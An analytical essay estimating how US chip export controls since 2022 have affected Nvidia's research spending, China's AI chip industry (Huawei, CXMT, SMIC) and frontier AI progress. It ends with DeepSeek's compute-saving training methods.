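Two widely quoted numbers are easy to misuse as estimates of lost sales. Nvidia's 2025 charge of $4.5 billion on the H20 was a one-off expense and is a poor guide to future sales. The "nearly $50 billion" that Kress warned of losing is what Nvidia thought the whole Chinese market for AI chips would grow to. Nvidia would have had to share that market with Huawei and others, and it was lobbying against the controls when it gave the figure.

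Research budgets depend on the net loss, which is the lost sales minus what Nvidia earns by selling the same production capacity to other buyers. Because other buyers were waiting, Nvidia could use most of the capacity for other sales, often at a higher profit. Chinese customers paid roughly $12,000 for an H20, judging by Epoch AI's totals, while an H100 made from the same amount of silicon sold for about $25,000. The exception is the 700,000 or so H20s stranded in August 2025, which had no other buyer. At $12,000 each, they would have brought in about $8 billion, which is a reasonable estimate of the net loss for fiscal 2026.

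Nvidia's results are consistent with a small net loss from export controls. The company beat even the original $190 billion goal by $26 billion. In August 2026 it forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Actual revenue was $113.4 billion, excluding the licensed Hopper sales.

After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Jefferies forecast a loss of $44 billion to $62 billion, while Nvidia still expects 75% growth. The difference between gross and net losses may also reconcile these forecasts. UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri estimated that export controls put up to 10% of revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, an article on a German investment site.

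Nvidia's results and its forecast for the current quarter add up to about $424 billion for fiscal 2027, so 75% growth would mean about $740 billion the year after. The Jefferies range is 6% to 8% of that. Jefferies's forecast and Nvidia's can both be right if Jefferies was counting sales to data centres that serve Chinese customers, because Nvidia expects to sell those chips elsewhere, but they conflict if Jefferies meant the loss after resale.

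### What happened to Nvidia's research

Nvidia's research spending more than doubled in two years. It spent $6.3 billion on research in the quarter to April 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The company might have spent even more with full access to the Chinese market, so the growth alone does not show whether lost sales reduced its research spending.

Lost sales can reduce research by leaving a company short of money. That clearly did not happen to Nvidia, whose operating profit in fiscal 2026 was $130.4 billion, seven times its research budget. ITIF's premise about the size of the American market also fails for AI chips, at least during the boom. Customers headquartered in the United States bought $149.6 billion of Nvidia's products that year, more than Nvidia had sold worldwide the year before. Some of those customers are cloud companies that rent the chips to users in other countries,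 but their demand has not depended on China.

A company with plenty of money may still do less research if it expects to sell fewer of the resulting chips. This effect is harder to dismiss. A Chinese market of $50 billion would add at most 12% to Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue, which might justify a few more projects. Nvidia also lost some engineering time directly to the controls, because it had to design slower chips for China and then abandon them.

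Nvidia's past budgets give a rough upper limit on the total effect. In fiscal 2025, fiscal 2026 and the first quarter of fiscal 2027, its research spending rose by 6 to 7 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. At 6 cents, the gross loss of $27 billion would have reduced research spending by about $1.6 billion, or 9% of its research budget. The net loss of $8 billion would have reduced it by about $0.5 billion, or 3%. Both estimates are probably too high, because the AI boom led Nvidia to expand both research and sales, and some of the extra research would have happened without the extra revenue.

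### Why the main studies disagree

Published estimates range from a 30% cut in American chip research to no harm. They cover different policies, periods and companies.

| Study | Method | Policy | Companies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group, 2020 | Forecast | Full decoupling | US chip industry | Research falls by $12 billion, or 30% |
| ITIF, 2025 | Forecast from 2024 data | Full decoupling | US chip industry | Research falls by about $14 billion, or 24% |
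| New York Fed, 2024 | Observation, 2007 to 2022 | Restrictions on named Chinese organisations | 126 affected US suppliers in many industries | Revenue falls by 8.6%; research not reported |
| CSIS | Observation, two years before and after | October 2022 controls | 30 large chip-sector companies | Research rises by 68% at affected companies and 27% at others |

The Boston Consulting Group forecast was about a complete break between the American chip industry and China, which has not happened. Chinese customers still bought about $77 billion of chips from American companies in 2024. The forecast is therefore untested, and it is not evidence about the narrower controls the United States did impose.

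ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses the same scenario with newer data. It removes the full $77 billion of Chinese sales and multiplies the loss by 17.7%, the share of revenue that American chip companies spent on research in 2024. By this estimate, research spending falls by about $14 billion in the first year and $17 billion in the tenth. In ITIF's milder cases, it falls by about $3 billion if companies lose a quarter of their Chinese revenue and by about $1 billion if they lose a tenth.

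ITIF calls the fixed 17.7% rate conservative because companies usually cut research by a larger percentage than revenue when sales fall. The rate is far too high for Nvidia, which has been adding only 6 or 7 cents of research spending per extra dollar of revenue. Nvidia's research budget grew by $5.6 billion in fiscal 2026, 40% of the research spending that ITIF forecasts the whole industry would lose under full decoupling.

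In the model, American companies also find no buyers to replace their lost Chinese customers, and foreign competitors pick up the sales. The model covers every type of chip. The category that includes AI processors accounts for about a third of the lost revenue, and much of the rest comes from products such as memory, analog chips and sensors.

The effect on worldwide AI progress depends partly on who picks up the lost sales. In ITIF's model, $20.6 billion goes to South Korean companies and $9.1 billion to Chinese ones. SK Hynix and Samsung could spend some of their gains on better high-bandwidth memory, which would end up in American AI systems. ITIF was asking about American companies, so it had no reason to count the research that foreign companies would do instead.

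The New York Fed study, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, has the most careful design. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies, universities and institutes to its restricted lists, then used supply-chain records to find their American suppliers. They compared each affected supplier with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to anyone on the lists. The comparison covers the three years before and after each listing. Because the companies are matched by industry, an industry-wide slump should not distort it.

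Affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers and dropped other customers in China, apparently because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. They did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6% compared with similar companies. Their share prices dropped by an average of 2.5% within 20 trading days of a listing, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value.

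That seems to contradict Nvidia's experience, but the study's financial data stop in 2022, just as the AI boom began. The study also measures the effect of listing particular organisations, whereas the October 2022 rules restricted advanced chips for all of China. Its averages describe a typical supplier, while progress in AI depends heavily on a few very unusual ones. Crosignani and colleagues did not report research spending, but they found no significant cut in capital spending and suggest that the controls left companies' long-term investment opportunities largely intact.

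CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examines research spending directly, but its design is weaker. It sorts the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip-sector firms, into those affected by the controls and those unaffected, based on their calls with investors. It compares the two groups' research spending in the two years before and after the controls. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, spending rose by about 30% in both groups. After the October 2022 controls, it rose much faster at the affected companies.

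The 68% increase does not mean that the controls helped. The companies that the 2022 rules hit hardest sold advanced AI hardware, and ChatGPT's success was about to multiply demand for it. CSIS gives this explanation, along with government subsidies, continued access to leading customers and suppliers, and the high profits of dominant companies. The sample may also be biased, because CSIS chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, and a company that the controls had badly damaged might already have dropped out.

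The CSIS result rules out a large absolute fall in research spending among the leading companies, but it cannot show how much more they would have spent without the controls. A better test would compare AI chip companies that depended heavily on China with similar ones that did not, but there are too few such companies for reliable statistics.

### Equipment makers and smaller chip companies

Companies without a long queue of AI customers are more exposed. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes the debate over the controls as most heated in the chipmaking equipment industry. This is because toolmakers have few possible customers. If a Chinese factory cannot buy a machine, TSMC will buy it instead only if TSMC is expanding and needs that kind of machine. The AI boom encourages such expansion, and CSIS notes that TSMC and other leading manufacturers remained key customers.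 But a machine designed for older generations of chips may have no equally good buyer outside China.

The CSIS study of 30 companies is little help here because it gives one average for all the firms the 2022 controls affected, so rapid growth at AI chip designers could hide a problem at toolmakers.

Some of the sales that American toolmakers lost went to toolmakers in allied countries. Crosignani and colleagues describe how Chinese companies bought more lithography machines from ASML after the United States restricted its own suppliers, until the Dutch government also imposed limits. The shift hurt American companies but gave ASML more money for research, and the world's most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines.

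Sales lost to Chinese toolmakers are harder to win back. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that local equipment suppliers are gaining market share. A factory that has spent years adapting its production to a Chinese machine may not switch back if Washington lifts the controls.

For toolmakers and smaller chip companies, the New York Fed results are a better guide than Nvidia's accounts. A company that loses 8.6% of its revenue and keeps spending the same share of revenue on research will spend 8.6% less on research. Capital spending held steady in the study, but this is limited reassurance because research budgets pay largely for people, and the affected companies cut jobs. Banks also lent them less and charged higher interest, which matters to small companies that borrow to develop products. More companies now face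 this risk, since the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper.

Many of these smaller companies make products that have little effect on frontier AI, such as sensors or power chips. Memory chips matter more, but the damage to that business came partly from China's own restrictions. ITIF reports that Micron plans to stop supplying server chips to China because China banned its products from critical infrastructure in 2023. Micron can at least shift effort into high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide.

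Cuts to equipment research would take longer to affect AI than cuts to chip research. A toolmaker has to develop a machine, a factory has to install it and learn to use it, and designers have to create chips for the new process. A cut made in 2026 might not affect AI laboratories until the 2030s. It could then matter more than any change to Nvidia's budget, because a weaker generation of machines holds back every chip designer. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to express it in days.

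### From research budgets to delay

A new AI chip typically takes three to four years to go from early design work to large shipments, so the chips on sale in 2026 come mostly from research done before the H20 ban of April 2025. Lost H20 sales could not noticeably affect Nvidia's products until about 2028, and laboratories would then need time to install the chips and train systems on them.

Nvidia's research budget grew by 43% in fiscal 2026. If it keeps growing at that rate but stays 3% lower than it would have been, in line with the net loss, it will reach any given level about 30 days later. If new chip designs also arrive 30 days later, the chips available at any moment will be about 4% slower, because chip speed doubles roughly every 17 months. Under the time-shift formula, 4% less compute would eventually delay the frontier by about 16 days if algorithmic efficiency depends on compute,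 or seven days if efficiency triples each year regardless of compute.

| Assumption about Nvidia's lost sales | Cut in research | Delay in chip designs | Delay at the world frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia resells most of the capacity | 3% | 30 days | 7 to 16 days |
| Nvidia resells none of it | 9% | 88 days | 21 to 47 days |

Both rows overstate the likely effect. They treat a loss in one year as permanent, although most of the net loss came from a single batch of H20s. They also assume that money alone sets the pace of chip design, although Nvidia also depends on better manufacturing from TSMC and better memory from its suppliers. Some frontier developers also depend less on Nvidia. Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, designs many of its own chips.

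A reasonable guess for the controls since 2022 is therefore a delay of zero to one week, starting around 2028. ITIF's warning could still prove right for a company with thin profits and no backlog, but Nvidia in 2026 fits that description poorly.

### What would revive the argument

A sharp fall in demand for AI chips would remove the buyers who now take China's place. Net losses would then approach gross losses, and the bottom row of the table would apply. Nvidia would also have to honour large purchase commitments made during the shortage, so Chinese orders would be worth more to it than they are today.

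Even then, Nvidia could probably afford its research for some time. In the quarter to July 2026, its operating expenses, which include research, were $8.2 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion. It keeps about 75% of revenue after paying to make its products, so at that margin quarterly revenue could fall to about $11 billion before it no longer covered those expenses. A slump would reduce the margin too, and companies usually cut research well before they run out of money. But a slump that severe would also cut investment in data centres and AI laboratories, which would slow frontier AI progress far more than the lost Chinese sales.

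Chinese chip companies could also win customers in other countries. ITIF argues that sudden rule changes encourage foreign buyers to choose Chinese suppliers, who don't depend on export licences from Washington. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* acknowledges that the controls cost American companies sales but says the greater danger is that China develops substitutes and sells them worldwide, including in the United States. ITIF therefore wants to loosen the chip controls, while the CSIS contributor wants allies to enforce them together so that no foreign competitor can replace the lost American sales.

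Some CSIS researchers doubt that the controls can work for long in either form. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* suggests that the costs to American industry may outweigh the security benefits in the long term, which in this industry is only a few years away. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, recommends pairing targeted controls with sustained investment in American innovation. Public money could easily pay for as much research as Nvidia may have lost. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $280 billion for American research and chip manufacturing, though companies and laboratories would need to spend such money on the right projects.

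Nvidia's accounts show only part of what it could lose in third markets. In fiscal 2026, customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China bought $4.3 billion of its products, or 2% of the total. Taiwanese customers bought another $42.3 billion, but they include companies that build servers for buyers elsewhere. If Chinese competitors took a quarter of both amounts, Nvidia would lose about $12 billion in sales. At 6 cents of research per dollar of sales, that is $0.7 billion of research, or 4% of its research budget. The risk is larger if American cloud companies also lose foreign customers to competitors that use Chinese chips, because the cloud companies would buy less from Nvidia.

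A loss this large requires Chinese companies to offer competitive chips abroad in large numbers, which they can do only once they make more than China wants to use.

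## Weighing China's parallel chip industry

Chinese companies do not yet make enough AI chips for China, let alone for export. Huawei, the country's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese governments and companies are spending heavily to increase production. This could speed up frontier AI progress worldwide if it adds chips that the world would not otherwise have, or slow it down if Chinese factories use up scarce memory and chipmaking machines that better factories would have used to produce more compute.

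### How much China spends

The largest source of state money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, a total of roughly $100 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone*. Local governments add their own money. The city of Hefei paid for about 80% of the first project of ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), now China's largest maker of working memory. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* describes how Hefei took shares in the company instead of giving it grants, so the city risked losses and now shares in the gains.

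CXMT spent 185.2 billion yuan (about $28 billion) on research, factories and equipment from 2023 to 2025, twice its revenue, and lost 21 billion yuan. Then the AI boom made memory scarce. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as the Big Fund's first round. CXMT also raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange. At least one major Chinese chipmaker can now pay for much of its own expansion.

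Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because CXMT spent money it had received from the state. Most of the spending also has little to do with AI chips. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, warn that Chinese support is especially hard to measure because much of it comes from local governments. They estimate that, relative to the size of its market, China subsidises chips about as much as other countries do.

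### What the money produces

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's when measured in H100s. The Huawei estimate starts from how much memory the company can obtain. The last column of the table applies each chip's rated speed.

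| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory from stockpiles and smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

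About two-fifths of this compute depends on foreign memory, and Huawei will probably use up its stockpile of that memory this year. Epoch AI expects that, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output will stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Counting chips with ordinary memory as well, Huawei's chips with Chinese memory supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output.

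Some of the processors were foreign as well. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, in breach of the controls. Past Huawei output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do.

Some of these chips go to Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, the power for its computers at 170 megawatts, and its cost at $6.4 billion. Horinger has about 7% as much compute as the largest American site and roughly a quarter as much as Colossus 1, the older xAI data centre that Anthropic rents. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow by 74% in 18 months, reaching 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Over the same period, the compute of the world's largest data centre would grow nearly sixfold if it kept doubling every seven months.

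### Why Huawei makes so little compute

Memory is the tightest limit at present. CXMT devoted only 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT's yield, the share of chips that meet specifications, is also low. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites Reuters sources who put it at 20% to 30% for HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix achieves about 70%, so it gets roughly 2.3 to 3.5 times as many usable chips from the same number of attempts. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

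The shortage has pushed up prices. Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for memory from unofficial channels, and Huawei and three competitors have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that sales at Cambricon, one of the three, fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. CXMT could in principle move more of its factories to high-bandwidth memory, but its main business earned a gross margin of 85% in the first half of 2026, which gives it a commercial reason to hold back.

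Even with enough memory, Huawei's processors would be slower than Nvidia's. SMIC cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so it has to print each fine layer in several passes with older ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's new Rubin chips use. SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser. To make faster chips, Huawei must therefore use more silicon in each one.

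Larger pieces of silicon are harder to make without defects. If defects fall evenly and 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, the yield of a processor with area *A* at the same defect rate is

yield = 0.7^(*A*/137)

For an 800-square-millimetre AI processor, this gives a yield of about 12%. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that SMIC's yields at 7 nanometres were below 50%, compared with TSMC's 90%. Huawei seems to have adapted by making its processors smaller. The Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each, while the older 910C has two of about 665. McGuire points out that the 950 also has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C.

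Weak software slows Huawei's chips further. Developers describe CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, as unstable and badly documented, while Nvidia has refined its equivalent, CUDA, for almost two decades. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run. Huawei's 910C is rated at 76% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60% as well.

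These limits will change in importance. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei on the assumption that Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute for each gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Better Chinese memory production closes much of the gap, but slower processors open part of it again.

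### The optimistic forecasts

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation until 2028, but Nvidia is improving faster. Nvidia's best chip is now about seven times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects that gap to grow to about 17 times in 2027. The Ascend 970, which Huawei plans to ship in late 2028, should come close to a chip that Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

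Huawei hopes to make up for weak chips by connecting up to 8,192 of them in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This could work for some tasks, but messages between distant chips pass through shared links, and Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much those links slow the system. McGuire calculated that even with generous assumptions about production, Huawei could build only about 600 such systems by 2027.

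Some optimistic claims about China's chips have already proved wrong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", while he was lobbying to sell more chips there. Blablová and Rahman did not accept that China was about to overtake the West, but they thought its next chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300 and 22 for its Rubin.

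Low forecasts of Chinese AI chip output have also been wrong. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000, the number in McGuire's most aggressive scenario. Much of the difference may come from stockpiled and smuggled parts, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce, but it is a reason to be cautious about any precise forecast.

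The main reason to expect higher output is that China may make more of its own memory. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes trial production that could lead to mass production in 2027, with Alibaba's chip subsidiary and Cambricon already testing samples. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's memory makers expand enough for Huawei to produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is more than ten times Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2028, and 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. But if Nvidia's output keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI forecasts for 2026 to 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 3% to 4% of Nvidia's.

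After that, much depends on LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking processors to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei reports a 54% gain in density from a partly folded phone chip, but the first AI chip to use the method is due in 2030. A large AI chip is also much harder to stack than a phone chip because it runs hotter and has more defects.

### What Huawei's chips add and what they use up

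Huawei's 2026 output equals about 1.6% of the world's AI compute, if the total reaches 55 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Because the chips go to Chinese laboratories, which trail the frontier, they can help the leading laboratories only indirectly. A Chinese company that gets Huawei chips may rent fewer Nvidia chips abroad, leaving more for others. If every Huawei chip freed the same amount of Nvidia compute, and frontier laboratories received their proportional share, the world frontier would advance by three to six days. The real gain must be smaller, because Chinese companies are short of compute and would mostly use the Huawei chips in addition to the Nvidia chips they rent.

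The inputs that Huawei uses count against this gain. The table's 80,000 chips with smuggled memory provide the processing power of about 40,000 H100s. That memory has enough capacity for about 27,000 B300s, which would provide the processing power of about 90,000 H100s. Each chip that Huawei builds with foreign high-bandwidth memory can therefore lower the world's total compute. The loss is smaller for stockpiled memory, which is largely an older type that Nvidia's current chips do not use.

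Chinese chipmakers also buy some of the same machines as chipmakers elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of chip-stacking machine, rose from about 27% in early 2025 to 45% at the end of the year. Sales to China may have delayed deliveries to other customers, although the revenue also gives Besi a reason to expand.

Ordinary memory, by contrast, may be the Chinese chip industry's most useful contribution to American AI laboratories at present. CXMT earns about 10% of world revenue from working memory, and the factories it is building or negotiating could raise its production from about 300,000 wafers a month to more than 600,000. As CXMT supplies more phones and computers, Samsung and SK Hynix can probably move more of their own production to high-bandwidth memory. The controls contribute little to this, because they deny CXMT some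 of the machines it wants.

Much Chinese spending repeats work that others have finished. Nvidia, for example, released its last 7-nanometre chip in 2020. This duplication is expensive for China, but it slows progress at the world frontier only where it takes engineers, machines or materials away from someone closer to the frontier.

Chinese data centres may leave some of the finished chips unused, with media reports putting the share as high as 80%. One possible reason is that the controls convinced Beijing that AI chips matter, and state companies then bought them to please officials, but the evidence for this explanation is weak.

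### Whether Chinese experience lowers costs elsewhere

Chinese production could still help everyone if it taught the whole industry to make chips more cheaply. Chipmakers learn by doing: each batch teaches them how to avoid defects in the next. Goldberg and colleagues estimate this effect with price and output data from 2004 to 2019. In their model, a producer's unit cost is proportional to *H*^γ, where γ is negative and *H* stands for experience:

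*H* = 1 + own past output of a chip generation + α × own past output of other generations + μ × other producers' past output of the same generation

The parameter μ determines how much producers learn from one another. Goldberg and colleagues find substantial learning across borders, and the learning effects in their data look much smaller when they leave out cross-border learning. Their overall learning rate is about 22%, which by the usual convention means that unit costs fall by 22% each time experience doubles.

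Even with perfect sharing, the Chinese industry would add little to worldwide progress, though that result seems to favour it. Suppose Chinese factories add 5% to everyone's experience with a chip generation. At a 22% learning rate, γ is about −0.36, and costs fall to 1.05^(−0.36) of their previous level, a drop of 1.7%. SMIC is also gaining experience with a generation that TSMC mastered years ago, and with a multi-pass method that factories with better machines need much less.

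The controls have cut many of the links through which such lessons spread. Goldberg and colleagues cannot observe those links directly, but they suggest that knowledge travels through customers who order from several foundries, through equipment suppliers, and through licences, joint research and engineers who change jobs. All of these require companies to cooperate. The study's data end before the strictest controls took effect. In a newspaper column, Goldberg (2024) uses the same finding to explain why chip policies succeeded in Taiwan and South Korea and failed in China, which had less access to foreign technology.

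State money is reaching Chinese AI companies faster than they can use it well. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* draws a more hopeful comparison with the solar panel and electric car industries, which Beijing also built with state capital. Cheap Chinese solar panels benefited buyers in other countries, but Chinese AI chips are unlikely to do the same for American laboratories, because companies that use them anywhere in the world risk American sanctions.

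If subsidies cut prices without spreading knowledge, they can also discourage investment elsewhere. Goldberg and colleagues call this market stealing.

### If SMIC had been free to buy machines

Chip historian Chris Miller argues in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that SMIC would have taken market share from Western companies if it could have bought extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It would have received its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. He thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more, Beijing would have paid for a large expansion, and SMIC would likely have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies would then have expected lower profits and invested less. Miller notes that this has already happened with older types of chips,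 for which China can buy the machines it needs.

The best machines alone would not have guaranteed SMIC's success. Intel has them too, yet SMIC overtakes it in Miller's scenario. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, so SMIC would also have needed years of help from suppliers and customers. Still, SMIC reached 7 nanometres without the best machines, so it would probably have gone further with them.

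Miller's scenario also starts too early for an estimate of the controls since 2022. The United States began pressing the Dutch in 2018 to keep extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines out of China, so SMIC would still have had none without the later equipment controls. It would have had more of the older lithography machines and more American tools.

Equipment controls can reduce the world's chip supply, whereas chip controls mostly change who buys the chips. The reduction may be small at first, if other companies buy the machines that SMIC cannot. Over several years, however, equipment makers build fewer machines because their market is smaller, so the world produces fewer chips.

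Western investment makes up for part of the loss. As an invented example, suppose SMIC would have supplied 10% of the world's AI chips by 2030, and Western companies would have cut their output by half that amount.

| AI chip output in 2030 | Without equipment controls | With equipment controls | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 10 | 0 | −100% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 95 | +5.6% |
| World | 100 | 95 | −5% |

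Equipment controls can speed up or slow down the frontier, depending on who can buy which chips. If chip controls keep Western chips out of China, American laboratories draw only on the supply in the middle row. They have 5.6% more compute, so the time-shift formula puts them 10 to 22 days ahead. If chips trade freely, Chinese companies that cannot buy from SMIC compete for Western chips, and everyone draws on the supply in the bottom row. The frontier then arrives 9 to 20 days later.

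The offset from Western investment is probably less than half during the current boom. TSMC and its customers cannot meet demand, so extra chips from SMIC would hardly have made new Western factories unprofitable. The offset might have been larger around 2020, when companies were planning factories without knowing the boom would come.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory are part of the equipment controls but are an exception to this argument. Memory that Samsung or SK Hynix cannot sell to Huawei can go into Nvidia's chips, which get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's do. The memory controls therefore probably raise world compute in the short run, but they could lower it later if Chinese orders would have paid for new memory factories.

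### Whether the controls caused the investment

China's drive to make its own chips began long before October 2022. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026) describes its purpose as raising the country's self-sufficiency to 40% in 2020 and 70% in 2025. Hefei backed CXMT in 2016. A 2017 national AI plan identified hardware as a weakness.

The sizes of the Big Fund's three rounds allow only a loose estimate of how much the 2022 controls enlarged the third. The second round, in 2019, was 47% larger than the first. If the third, in 2024, had grown by the same proportion, it would have raised 300 billion yuan, but it raised 344 billion. The difference of about $6.6 billion is 13% of the round. But American restrictions on Huawei may already have enlarged the 2019 round, and other causes may have enlarged the 2024 one, since the United States, Japan, South Korea and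 India also increased their support for chipmakers after 2020.

Some investment openly responds to the controls. In June 2026, Chinese chip companies created a 3.91 billion yuan fund to counter American restrictions, as Cao reports in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (2026). In its plan for electronics manufacturing from 2026 to 2030, the government gives chips top priority among basic industries and promises to solve "choke points", according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*. But the fund is tiny compared with the Big Fund, and the plan continues a policy more than a decade old.

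The controls have probably had more influence on customers. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls and, according to Huang, 50% by May 2025. Chinese companies that would rather use Nvidia's chips now order from Huawei and help it find faults in its software. A prolonged halt in H200 shipments could speed this switch, an industry analyst told Tao. Beijing might have protected Huawei anyway, as its refusal to admit most H200s suggests, but turning away better chips would have been harder if American supply had looked dependable.

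These extra customers and funds cannot add much to output yet, because Huawei can already sell what it makes and a shortage of memory keeps it from making more. So far the controls have reduced Chinese production of advanced chips, by withholding machines and memory, more than they have increased it by encouraging investment. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese suppliers can make the machines the controls withhold.

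Through their effect on China's chip industry, the controls since 2022 will probably have sped up or slowed frontier AI progress by no more than about four days by the end of 2026. A four-day shift would take a 1% change in the world's AI compute, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents, which is slightly more than all of Huawei's chips with Chinese memory provide this year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei's 3% to 4% share would shift progress by at most 5 to 16 days, even if every chip existed because of the controls.

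## Testing whether scarcity produced efficiency gains that the whole field uses

Chinese factories add little to the world's compute, but Chinese research could still matter because DeepSeek and several of its competitors publish their methods. Many people argue that the controls forced Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip, and that everyone now benefits. That would speed up frontier progress worldwide only if the chip shortage caused the advances, leading laboratories elsewhere adopted them, and the methods improved the best systems instead of only making older capabilities cheaper.

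The DeepSeek method that is most clearly a response to the controls is the least useful to anyone with unrestricted chips. DeepSeek's more widely useful methods would have been worth developing even without the controls.

### How DeepSeek saves compute

Most of the argument is about DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2.788 million hours of chip time, for about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The chips were H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the first export rules. An H800 has the processing power of an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

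V3's first saving is in memory. While a model writes, it stores notes on every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. In a long conversation, these notes can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 stores only a compressed version of them, which reduces the memory they need by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, as much as a standard H100, so the controls did not create the problem this method solves.

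V3 also uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or weights, for each token. Its expert layers each contain 256 small networks, and a router picks the eight that seem best suited to the token. This gives DeepSeek the benefits of a very large model with roughly the computation of a much smaller one. However, the experts sit on different chips, so expert layers rely heavily on the links between chips, the one part of the H800 that the controls had weakened. A laboratory designing purely around the H800's limits might have avoided expert layers.

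DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for much of the arithmetic in training. Chips of the H100's generation process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, but the rounding errors can add up and spoil the training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company combined 8-bit numbers with more precise ones to prevent this. The H100 has the same 8-bit hardware as DeepSeek's chips, so an American laboratory could save as much computing time.

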